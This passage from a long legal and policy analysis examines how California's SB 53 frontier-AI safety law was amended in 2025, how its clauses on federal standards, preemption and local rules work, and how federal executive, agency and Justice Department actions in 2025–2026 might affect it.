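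No state can write a law that survives a clear and valid override by Congress, but it can make a law harder for a particular override to reach. The House moratorium, for example, left room for criminal penalties and, on a generous reading, for general laws that treat AI like any other product. A legislator who wanted to follow McNerney's advice might have strengthened California's general whistleblower or consumer protection laws instead of writing new ones for AI companies.

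Wiener's amendments added duties that applied only to AI developers and that the state would enforce with civil fines. The House text would have blocked this kind of law most clearly. On the same day that McNerney warned of a revived moratorium, the amendments made the bill more vulnerable to one. The July text included a clause yielding to federal preemption, but such a clause concedes Congress's power and gives the state no protection against it.

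McNerney had voted for SB 53 in May, and his warning is good evidence that legislators were still concerned about Congress after the 99–1 vote. It is not evidence that this concern shaped SB 53, and the July text suggests that the concern had little effect on the bill's main duties.

The privacy committee then made the bill tougher despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Under changes that Wiener accepted, large developers would have to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, report when a model first crossed one of their own danger thresholds, and disclose whether they could shut their models down. The committee also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It made one concession to smaller companies,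 limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

The committee's analysis cited the Working Group's report and the RAISE Act to justify the audits, and did not discuss Congress. The moratorium's defeat may have made members bolder, but they were not holding back for fear of provoking another attempt.

### What the legislature cut in September

By 5 September legislators had undone much of this. They made three major cuts:

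- They removed the annual independent audits that were due to start in 2030.
- They took away the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology would instead recommend changes to the legislature.
- They lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

They also raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties to $500 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models used only by their own staff, and would instead send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The theft of a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, would count as a critical safety incident only if someone died or was injured. But the bill now required frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which the July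 committee had exempted, to publish basic facts about their models and report incidents.

The September amendments removed the audits and the $10 million maximum fine, which the privacy committee had added only seven weeks earlier. Wiener's text of 8 July required no audits and left the size of the fines blank. However, Wiener himself had proposed the Attorney General's rulemaking power.

The cut in penalties was also smaller than it sounds. Under the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly and repeatedly broke the law in a way that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The maximum for a first such violation was $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem. The September text replaced this scale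 with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and dropped the grace period. This lowered the maximum for the worst repeat offenders but raised it for minor lapses. Trade groups complained that a company could face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

### Who asked for the cuts

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". This can be checked against a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which the committee printed in its July analysis. The groups objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" over the law's scope. They opposed treating contractors as employees, complained that the bill demanded too much detail about safety measures, and found its definitions of catastrophic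 risk and dangerous capability confusing. They also wanted companies to be able to use their existing model cards as transparency reports. In the September text, they got at least part of what they wanted on every point.

The Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association did not get everything they wanted. Legislators refused to replace the test of a developer's size with one based on the danger of its models, and they did not give companies 60 days to fix violations. The three groups still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. Their July letter cannot directly explain the removal of the audit requirement, because it addressed the 8 July version, before the committee added audits. But the committee already knew about doubts that there were enough qualified auditors, and had delayed the requirement until 2030 for that reason.

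The trade groups based their case on the Working Group's report and Newsom's 2024 veto message. In the long excerpts the committee printed from their July and September letters, they did not cite the moratorium or warn that Congress would override a strict law. The federal argument reached Sacramento in other ways, including letters to Newsom from the Consumer Technology Association and OpenAI. The September text added a provision on federal incident-reporting standards, which federal pressure is more likely to have influenced than the cuts. Neither the committee nor the witnesses at the September hearing attributed any of the cuts to federal pressure.

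The timing of events in Congress also does not fit the cuts well. The bill expanded a week after the moratorium failed and shrank two months later, whereas cuts driven by fear of Congress should have come in May or June, when the moratorium was close to becoming law. Cruz's SANDBOX Act and Baumgartner's five-year moratorium came after the final amendments. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025) reported that a moratorium was "back in play", but by then the legislature had sent SB 53 to the governor.

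The AI Action Plan is the only federal step that came at the right time to have influenced the changes to the bill. It appeared a week after the privacy committee toughened the bill, and its threat to federal funding could have led legislators or Newsom's staff to conclude that audits and large fines would make California an easier target. That is a guess based only on the order of events. The industry's complaints would explain the timing equally well, and documents support that explanation.

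The Working Group's advice cannot explain the most important cuts. Adam Billen of Encode told the September hearing that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations. This fairly describes the new duties for smaller developers, because the experts had warned that small companies could also build risky models. But the committee noted that the audits just cut from the bill were in line with the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The group had also recommended protecting contractors and other outsiders who report dangers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. And it had wanted a way to keep the law's thresholds up to date, which became harder once any change needed a new legislative vote.

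### Newsom's veto as the rival cause

Newsom could veto the bill, as he had vetoed the one before it. Wiener told the September hearing that after July he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Billen said that the last round of amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", in a statement that the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) published. None of them said which cuts the governor's office had asked for.

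The veto also explains features of the bill that the September amendments did not touch. Wiener left SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models out of the July text, and MultiState reported that he ended one message announcing it with "No liability". In July the privacy committee twice pointed out that, unlike SB 1047, the bill only required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised SB 53 for avoiding the technical mandates that it believed had "plagued" the earlier bill. Wiener, the committee and Anthropic were all comparing SB 53 with the bill Newsom had vetoed, and they said little or nothing about what Congress might tolerate.

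The cuts do not follow from the reasons Newsom gave for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. He had objected that the bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models, yet the September text of SB 53 reserved the heaviest duties for larger companies than the July text had. He had also called for severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors, yet the maximum penalty fell. If his office wanted these cuts, it was probably not just applying the veto message. The threat of a second veto may simply have given bargaining power to anyone who could persuade the governor's staff, including the companies, because Wiener risked having no law for a second year if he refused weaker rules.

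The two causes may also overlap. California depends on federal money, and in 2025 the Action Plan threatened some of it. If Newsom pressed for a milder bill partly for that reason, federal pressure would have affected SB 53 through his office, and witnesses would truthfully have attributed the changes to talks with the governor. But that pressure would have reinforced a caution he already had. He vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, before Trump returned to office and about eight months before the House voted for a moratorium.

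The governor's written requests from August 2025 would be the best evidence for whether federal pressure or company lobbying led to the cuts. If his staff asked for the cuts because of federal funding or the prospect of a new moratorium, that would strongly support the federal explanation. If his staff repeated the companies' complaints about auditors and the Attorney General, federal pressure would explain little. Testimony from people in the negotiations would also help, although Wiener and Newsom both have reasons to describe the result as good policy rather than a concession.

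Comparing SB 53 with other bills gives a rough answer. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when no federal moratorium was in prospect. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act under the threat of a moratorium, and that bill included independent audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The comparison is imperfect, because New York's governor had not yet decided whether to sign, and legislatures often pass stricter bills than governors will accept. But New York's legislators wrote a much tougher bill under the same threat from Congress, which makes it hard to believe that the threat alone forced California's legislators to write a milder one.

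## What SB 53's clauses on federal and international standards do

If the threat of preemption changed SB 53's wording, the change should appear in the few clauses that deal with other governments' rules. The weakest of these requires companies to explain how they use outside standards, and the strongest lets a federal document replace a state duty. Several others mostly restate what a court would do anyway.

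### Outside standards in a company's framework

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large frontier developer's safety framework must address. In the enacted text that AGORA reproduces, the first is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The act does not define these terms or name any standard, so a company could cite guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU's Code of Practice, or a testing method that its competitors also use.

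The clause does not require a company to adopt any federal or international standard. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as making developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could write that it had considered the available standards and preferred its own methods. It would still have to address the standards, because a large developer that publishes a noncompliant framework risks a fine of up to $1 million.

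The clause has more force once a company commits to a particular standard. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so if a company promises to follow a NIST testing method and then doesn't, the Attorney General can sue. This makes an otherwise voluntary standard enforceable in California against a company that adopts it. The company can later drop the commitment, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification for the change within 30 days.

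This gives a company's lawyers a reason to be vague. A framework "informed by" a standard is much harder to violate than one that "follows" it. The legislature called for "standardized" reporting in its findings, but the act supplies no template. This clause probably won't make the frameworks much more alike unless the companies want that.

### How a federal document can replace a state report

The federal equivalence route is in section 22757.13, which also contains the duty to report critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets two conditions. The federal document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, though it doesn't have to require anyone to report to California. Its purpose must also be to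 assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A general federal rule on reporting data breaches might fail this second condition even if its deadline were very short.

A developer that wants to use the designated document declares its intent to OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it falls short of that standard, it violates state law. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES can choose whether to designate a document, but it must revoke the designation if the document stops passing the tests.

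Federal guidance is usually advisory, but the first test lets OES designate it because a document can pass if it "imposes or states" suitable standards. A developer that chose to comply through the designated guidance would then have to follow it or break state law, as under Illinois's SB 315.

### A 72-hour standard and a 30-day standard

Suppose two federal agencies publish guidance on AI incidents. Each agency covers the same four kinds of event as SB 53, asks for the same details, applies its guidance to every frontier developer, and states that the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The first agency asks developers to report to it within 72 hours of discovering an incident, while the second gives them 30 days.

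The first document's single 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than California's 15-day rule for most incidents, but looser than SB 53's 24-hour deadline for warning the authorities about imminent danger. Both California deadlines are in the same section, and OES has to compare the federal document with what that section requires.

OES might still call the document substantially equivalent, or it might wait until the agency added a 24-hour warning. Waiting would fit the act better, because courts must interpret it liberally to further its purposes, and a late warning does the most harm when lives are in danger. If OES did not wait, the act does not settle whether meeting the 72-hour standard would satisfy the whole section. A developer might argue that it would. The state could reply that the words "to the extent" excuse a developer only from duties that the federal document also covers.

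Suppose the agency adds the 24-hour warning and OES designates the document. A large developer files its declaration and then, on 1 March, discovers an incident that poses no imminent danger. It must report the incident to the federal agency by 4 March. If it does so on 3 March, it does not have to report the incident to OES.

If the company reports on 8 March, it has broken California law, even though California's own deadline would have been 16 March. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty clause punishes a failure to report an incident "as required by" the section, and for a developer that has filed a declaration, the section makes the federal standard the requirement. The company could object that the penalty clause does not mention federal standards, but that argument is therefore weak.

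The company might also try withdrawing its declaration on 8 March and reporting to OES before the 16th. The act sets no notice period for withdrawing, but the company had already missed the federal deadline on 4 March, and nothing in the text cancels a past violation.

A competitor that never filed a declaration could ignore the federal guidance and report to OES by 16 March. Filing one is therefore unattractive when the federal document is voluntary, because the developer has 12 fewer days and still has to report, only to a different office. It is more attractive when the federal standard is binding law, because the developer has to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway and the declaration saves it from filing a second report.

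The second document would almost certainly fail, because it gives developers twice as long as California does. The word "substantially" leaves OES some discretion, and a document with a later deadline might make up for it by covering near misses in which nobody is hurt. But these two documents differ only in their deadlines, so the second has nothing to offset the delay. If OES designated it anyway, a critic could argue in court that the office had exceeded its powers.

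Without a designation, the company would have to report to OES by 16 March and, if it followed the guidance, to the federal agency by 31 March. It could meet both deadlines by sending two reports on 16 March.

If the first agency relaxed its standard from 72 hours to 30 days, OES would have to revoke the designation, but the act gives it no deadline. Until OES did so, developers might claim that they only had to meet the weaker standard. California could answer that OES had designated the document as it stood at the time. OES could avoid the dispute by designating a dated version, so that later federal changes would not count until it had reviewed them.

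### What California would give up

A developer that used the equivalence route could send its incident reports only to the federal government. California could still punish a late report but might not know an incident had happened. SB 53 lets OES and the Attorney General pass reports to the federal government, but it cannot make federal officials share their reports with California, and it does not require developers to send OES a copy. OES could learn of an incident from a member of the public, whose reports it may review, or the Attorney General could hear of it from a whistleblower.

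California's annual summaries could also become less informative. They cover incidents that OES has reviewed, so they might omit an incident reported only to a federal agency. The legislature would then have less evidence about how often these incidents happen, and gathering that evidence was one of its stated reasons for requiring reports.

The developer would also lose a protection, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law only if developers submit them to OES. Federal disclosure rules would apply to a report sent to a federal agency.

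OES could deal with some of these problems before designating anything, for example by asking the federal agency to agree to share reports. The act neither requires such an agreement nor lists it among the tests.

### What the equivalence route leaves out

The route excuses a developer only from duties in the section on incident reporting. A separate section requires the developer to publish its framework and transparency reports, and to send OES regular summaries of risks from models that only its own staff use. Those duties still apply, even though the summaries go to OES as incident reports do. The route also does not affect the whistleblower protections, which are in the Labor Code.

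OES can designate only federal documents, so no international instrument qualifies, however strict. A developer that reported an incident to European regulators under the AI Act would still have to report it to California. Other states' laws do not qualify either, so a report to New York would not replace one to OES.

The route also does not, on its face, cover a voluntary agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An agreement between an agency and one company is not a law or regulation, and would be hard to classify as a guidance document. Even if OES classified it as one, an agreement about testing models would fail the first test unless it also set standards for reporting incidents. CAISI could instead publish guidance on incident reporting, which OES could designate if it passed both tests.

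SB 53 gave OpenAI much less than it had asked Newsom for in August. The act accepts no European commitment, and it lets a federal standard replace only one duty. A developer must meet that standard rather than just sign up to it, and no company can rely on it until a state agency has examined the federal document and adopted a regulation.

Reporting to California does not in turn exempt a developer from any federal rule, because SB 53's duties add to those in other laws.

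The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the route "may lay the framework for a national standard for adverse event reporting". It could help modestly by giving federal officials a benchmark to meet if they want their guidance to replace California's reports, but the state cannot make them write such guidance.

### Definitions that follow federal law

SB 53 also addresses the possibility that Congress or a federal agency will define frontier AI differently. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. If a federal law or regulation has adopted a definition, the department must align its recommendation with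 that definition as far as is consistent with the act's purposes.

Suppose Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 computing operations, ten times California's threshold. The department would have to recommend the federal figure unless it concluded that excluding models between the two thresholds would defeat the purpose of SB 53. It could reasonably conclude this if some of those models could help someone build a biological weapon.

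International standards carry less weight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The department must consider figures like this one but does not have to follow them. It might well reject the European figure, because the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

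The duty to align does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. If Congress adopted a narrower list of incidents, SB 53 would not direct the department to recommend that California do the same.

### Federal activity and federal contracts

The act excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. California could not have regulated federal agencies directly anyway, so the exclusion matters mainly to the companies that supply them. If a federal agency lawfully let a frontier model carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, and the attack caused $2 billion in damage, the developer's framework would not have had to address that risk. The developer also would not have to report the damage as harm from a catastrophic risk.

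The exclusion does not cover everything an agency does with a model. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. If a model escaped control while an agency was lawfully using it and someone died as a result, the developer would still have to report the incident.

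The act does not specify who decides whether a federal operation is lawful, so a developer might have to judge whether its own customer's operation is lawful, perhaps knowing little about it. The same exclusion applies to the whistleblower protections, so an employee who warned of a catastrophe that might result from lawful military use could not rely on SB 53's protection for reporting catastrophic dangers.

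Under a separate clause, section 5(d), the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The conflict must be one the developer cannot avoid. If a contract required a company to report incidents to the Pentagon, the company could report to California too, so the act would still apply. If a classified contract barred employees from telling state officials about a model, SB 53 could not protect an employee who told the Attorney General. It could still protect one who told a federal authority, unless the contract forbade that too.

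A CAISI agreement does not qualify for the equivalence route, but it might still matter here. If the agreement were a binding contract that barred a company from publishing certain test results, the company could argue that it no longer had to summarize them in its transparency report, though it would still have to publish the rest of the report. The act already lets companies redact material to protect national security or to comply with federal law, so the contract clause would make the most difference where neither of those grounds applied.

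California decides whether a federal standard is good enough under the equivalence route, but section 5(d) lets a federal agency and a company write a contract term that displaces part of the act without any state official's approval. The term displaces the act only where the two strictly conflict, but it does so even if the agency didn't need the term or the company asked for it.

### Yielding to preemption

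Section 5(e) provides that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This clause changes very little, because a valid federal law would override conflicting parts of the act anyway.

Section 5(e) would apply only if a court first found, under the ordinary preemption doctrines, that federal law preempted SB 53. The clause would have no effect if Congress passed nothing, and it does not give federal guidance or an executive order the power to override the act.

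The words "to the extent" show that California wants to keep whatever Congress leaves alone. They also suspend the affected duties rather than repeal them. If Congress had passed a five-year moratorium, California could have started enforcing SB 53 again when the moratorium ended, without passing a new law. Ordinary preemption would probably have led to the same result. Section 5(e) is much milder than an expiry clause like the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

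The severability clause, section 5(a), has more practical effect. If a court strikes down one provision of the act, or one application of it, the rest stays in force as long as it can work on its own. For example, if Congress overrode state rules on reporting AI incidents but left other state laws alone, California would lose its 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines, but large developers would still have to publish frameworks, including a description of how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

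The severability clause would also help the state in lawsuits unrelated to preemption. If a judge decided that requiring transparency reports violated developers' freedom of speech, the state could still require developers to report incidents. The clause would not help against a federal law that overrode every state rule on frontier AI safety, because little of SB 53 would remain.

### The ban on local rules

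SB 53 gives way to federal law, but Section 5(f) overrides city and county rules adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that are "specifically related to" how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. For example, it would override a San Francisco rule requiring OpenAI to hire an outside safety auditor, even though SB 53 itself requires no audits.

The ban keeps cities from adding stricter rules, but it is narrow. The word "specifically" makes it narrower than the "related to" clause in the federal airline statute. A city could still apply its general building code to a data center or collect its usual business taxes from an AI company. It could probably regulate how landlords or employers use AI, because that has little to do with the catastrophic risks in SB 53. It is less clear whether a city could refuse to buy models from developers that had not passed an audit. The city would be choosing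 a supplier, but it would also be pressuring a frontier developer over catastrophic risk.

Within its own borders, California accepted the argument that companies should not have to follow a patchwork of safety rules. This does not necessarily conflict with opposing the moratorium in Congress, because SB 53 replaced the local rules it banned with statewide duties for developers, whereas the moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them.

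### Which clauses came before the 2025 pressure

Some of these ideas are older than the moratorium. Wiener's vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was already written not to apply where federal law preempted it, in almost the same words as SB 53. It also had a severability clause and an exception for conflicting federal contracts.

| Clause in the enacted SB 53 | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, January 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
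|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks describe the use of outside standards | Developers must consider federal guidance and best practices | No | No | Yes |
| A federal document can replace state incident reporting | No | No | No | Yes |
| Definitions take account of federal law | A state agency considers federal thresholds when it updates the rules | No | The Attorney General considers federal and international thresholds | The Department of Technology considers both and aligns its advice with federal law or regulation |
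| Excludes lawful federal activity | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yields to conflicting federal contracts | Yes | No | Not in the committee's summary | Yes |
| Yields to federal preemption | Yes | No | Not in the committee's summary | Yes |
| Severability | Yes | No | Not in the committee's summary | Yes |
| Bans local rules | No | No | No | Yes |

The January column is empty because the bill then contained a single sentence. According to the California Legislature, that sentence declared an intent to pass safeguards for frontier models and to build the state's capacity to use AI, possibly drawing on the Working Group's findings. The gaps in the July column are weaker evidence that the bill lacked these clauses. The July summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no clause on federal contracts, federal preemption or severability, but the committee's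 September summary also omits all three, even though the final text contains them.

SB 1047 deferred to federal bodies more than SB 53 does in one respect. It would have required a California agency to write binding safety-audit rules consistent with guidance from NIST and the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). SB 53 doesn't require audits and has no comparable rule.

The contract clause is somewhat broader in SB 53 than in SB 1047. In SB 1047 it applied only to the section on developers' main safety duties, and the California Legislature specified that those duties still covered any use of a model outside the federal contract. SB 53's clause applies to the whole act, including the whistleblower protections, and lacks that specification. The words "to the extent" should usually produce the same result, but a company has slightly more room to argue otherwise.

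These older clauses are poor evidence that federal pressure changed SB 53. Wiener included them when Congress was not close to passing a moratorium, and a careful drafter would include such provisions anyway. The clauses added in September are more interesting: the equivalence route, the duty to align definitions, the description of outside standards, the exclusion for federal activity and the ban on local rules.

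The timing is consistent with federal influence on the new clauses. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists versions of the bill dated 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, with none in between. So the new clauses were first published at least three weeks after OpenAI's letter of 11 August, and more than a month after the White House threatened to limit funding for states with burdensome AI rules.

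The committee listed the exclusion for federal activity and the ban on local rules among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns, which supports a cause other than federal preemption pressure for these two clauses. Opponents might have wanted both even if Congress had never discussed preemption, since companies have reasons to avoid city regulations and disputes over their government work.

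The committee did not explain where the equivalence route came from. OpenAI is a plausible source, because in its letter it asked California to recognize federal compliance, which the route does in a limited form. Newsom's office is another, since he later cited the route as evidence that SB 53 was already aligned with possible federal standards. The Working Group may also have encouraged the idea by suggesting that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions to evaluate risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that passage in July, although the passage was about testing rather than incident reports.

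The equivalence route is the SB 53 provision most likely to have resulted from the federal debate. SB 1047 required developers to consider federal guidance but never let them follow it instead of state law. California added that option in 2025, while companies and the White House were complaining about overlapping state rules. The connection is an inference from the clause's timing and content. The concession was also small, because it did not reduce what developers had to report and could not take effect until the federal government produced a standard about as strict as California's.

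### What the state has done so far

It is unclear whether OES had designated any federal document by early December 2026. The act sets no deadline, and OES cannot make a designation until a suitable federal standard exists. Legislators did not assume that one would. In an analysis for the Assembly's vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection relayed a cost estimate in which OES would adopt regulations only "if warranted". The estimate put the office's total costs under the act, including reviewing incident reports and risk summaries, in the low millions of dollars a year.

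The Department of Technology's first report on the definitions is due by 1 January 2027, and it is unclear whether the legislature has received it. The department must consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and favor definitions that let a company work out before training a model whether the act will apply. If no federal law or regulation has defined frontier models or their developers by the time the department reports, it will have no federal definition to align with and will only have to consider federal guidance and foreign thresholds such as the EU's.

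## Whether the White House can displace SB 53 without Congress

A draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, leaked in November 2025, criticized SB 53 by name. According to Bullock, the draft also attacked Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The order Trump signed on 11 December still criticized Colorado but mentioned neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk. Bullock thought this reduced the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

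The order cannot override a state law by itself, and does not claim to. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) calls for the administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until there is one, to curb the most onerous state laws. It objects that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders. The complaints about bias and start-ups hardly apply to SB 53, which does not dictate a model's answers and covers few start-ups.

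### The Commerce Department's list

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation of state AI laws and identify the "onerous" ones. These had to include any law that requires models to alter truthful outputs, and any that may compel developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 53 would most obviously fall in the second category, because it consists largely of duties to disclose and report.

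The order cites a statute on Commerce's role in communications policy as authority for the review. Commerce needs little authority to publish its opinion of a state law, because the opinion binds nobody. If the department listed SB 53 in its review, developers would still have to comply with the law.

Other parts of the order depend on the list. A state loses eligibility for certain broadband money if one of its laws is on the list. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to start work on a disclosure standard within 90 days of the list's publication, so it has no deadline until the list is published.

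Commerce missed its deadline for publishing the list. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of the three steps due on 11 March. By early December 2026, there was still no sign that Commerce had published the list, which might include SB 53.

If Commerce does list SB 53, California can cite an unlikely ally, the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

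### The threat to federal money

The order threatens two kinds of funding. The first is "non-deployment" money from BEAD, the broadband program that Cruz had tried to use in the Senate. States had planned to spend this money on things other than building networks, and Bullock puts it at more than $21 billion nationwide. Commerce was supposed to issue a notice making states with listed laws ineligible for it, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

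The second kind is discretionary grants from any federal agency. Bullock estimates that Washington gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it in grants of this type. Agencies must consider whether they can refuse a grant to a state with an offending law unless the state signs a binding agreement not to enforce that law while it receives the money. For SB 53, California would have to promise not to seek fines from developers. The governor could not easily make that promise alone, because only the Attorney General, who is elected separately, can seek the fines.

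Commerce's authority to impose the BEAD condition is doubtful because Congress set a formula for dividing the money and did not mention AI. The order's justification is that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband projects, but Bullock finds this argument hard to take seriously. It is difficult to see how a safety framework published by Anthropic could slow cable installation in rural California.

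The states can also cite a November 2025 ruling against the Department of Transportation, which had tried that year to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. A federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause. But states would find it harder to protect BEAD money in court than transportation money. Congress exempted decisions about BEAD from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and a court hearing a challenge under the BEAD statute can overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. California would probably have to argue that its claim did not arise under that statute, which courts accept only in narrow circumstances.

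No federal agency is known to have withheld money from California because of SB 53. The threat to withhold funds also did not stop other states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the order, that states were increasingly passing AI laws.

### What the FCC and the FTC could do

The order calls for the FCC to consider adopting a federal "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would preempt conflicting state laws. In theory, this part of the order threatens SB 53 the most, because it covers the same subject as the act's frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

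Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The commission had never before claimed significant authority over AI development. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and they expect clear permission from Congress before an agency takes on a question of great economic and political importance. Bullock reports that even Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt to stretch the Communications Act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

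If the FCC found that it had the authority, the effect on SB 53 would depend on the standard it adopted. A weak standard that the commission declared exclusive could replace most of the act's disclosure duties, while a strict standard for incident reporting might qualify under the act's federal equivalence route.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further by proposing a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that users expect an AI system to pursue the users' goals, so a company may deceive them if it secretly steers answers toward another objective. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC argues that a state law requiring such steering conflicts with Section 5 and may be preempted.

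This theory barely applies to SB 53. Suppose a developer's framework promises that its model will refuse to help make a biological weapon. Refusing would go against the user's wishes, but few users would expect the model to help. The developer also chose the safeguard itself, and SB 53 required the developer to publish it. The FTC accepts that truthful disclosure can prevent deception, although it warned that a disclosure hidden in the terms of service might not be enough. Arnold & Porter note that, for this reason, laws on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with the proposal.

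A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation. In its comments, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the proposal exceeded the FTC's authority and could not preempt laws that Congress had not displaced. It also argued that the proposal violated the First Amendment by having a federal agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. It is unclear whether the FTC had adopted a final version by December.

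According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since the order. In The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, Wiener compared the push for preemption to "a Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back.

### The Justice Department's lawsuits

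The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, in a Justice Department memo that repeated the order's reasoning almost word for word. The task force's sole job is to challenge state AI laws. It can sue without new authority from Congress, but it must convince a judge that the state law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

The order suggests arguing that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. The first argument would probably fail against SB 53 because the act treats companies from every state alike. Bullock expected the task force to find "slim pickings" for the second, since there were few federal AI regulations for a state to contradict, and any company facing a costly and plainly preempted law could have sued already.

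The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California over SB 53 by early December 2026. It first intervened in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI had sued on 9 April to block the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The department moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affect racial groups and the sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026). Axios asked whether the intervention was part of the order's program, but the department did not immediately respond (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

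Colorado's Democratic attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, instead of defending the state's law, because legislators might soon replace it. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that on 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. On 14 May the state repealed the law and replaced it with one that has a compliance date of 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October the case was still open and enforcement was still suspended.

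The administration could fairly count this as a success, but it did not win a ruling that a state AI law was unconstitutional. Colorado was also an easy target because Governor Polis wanted Congress to override the law. SB 53 has no comparable opponents in California's government.

The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination. That argument also gave the Justice Department an easier way into court, because a 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join a private lawsuit over racial or sex discrimination under the Equal Protection Clause. The statute does not cover free speech cases, so to challenge SB 53 under the First Amendment, the department would probably need a developer to sue first and could then file in support of the developer.

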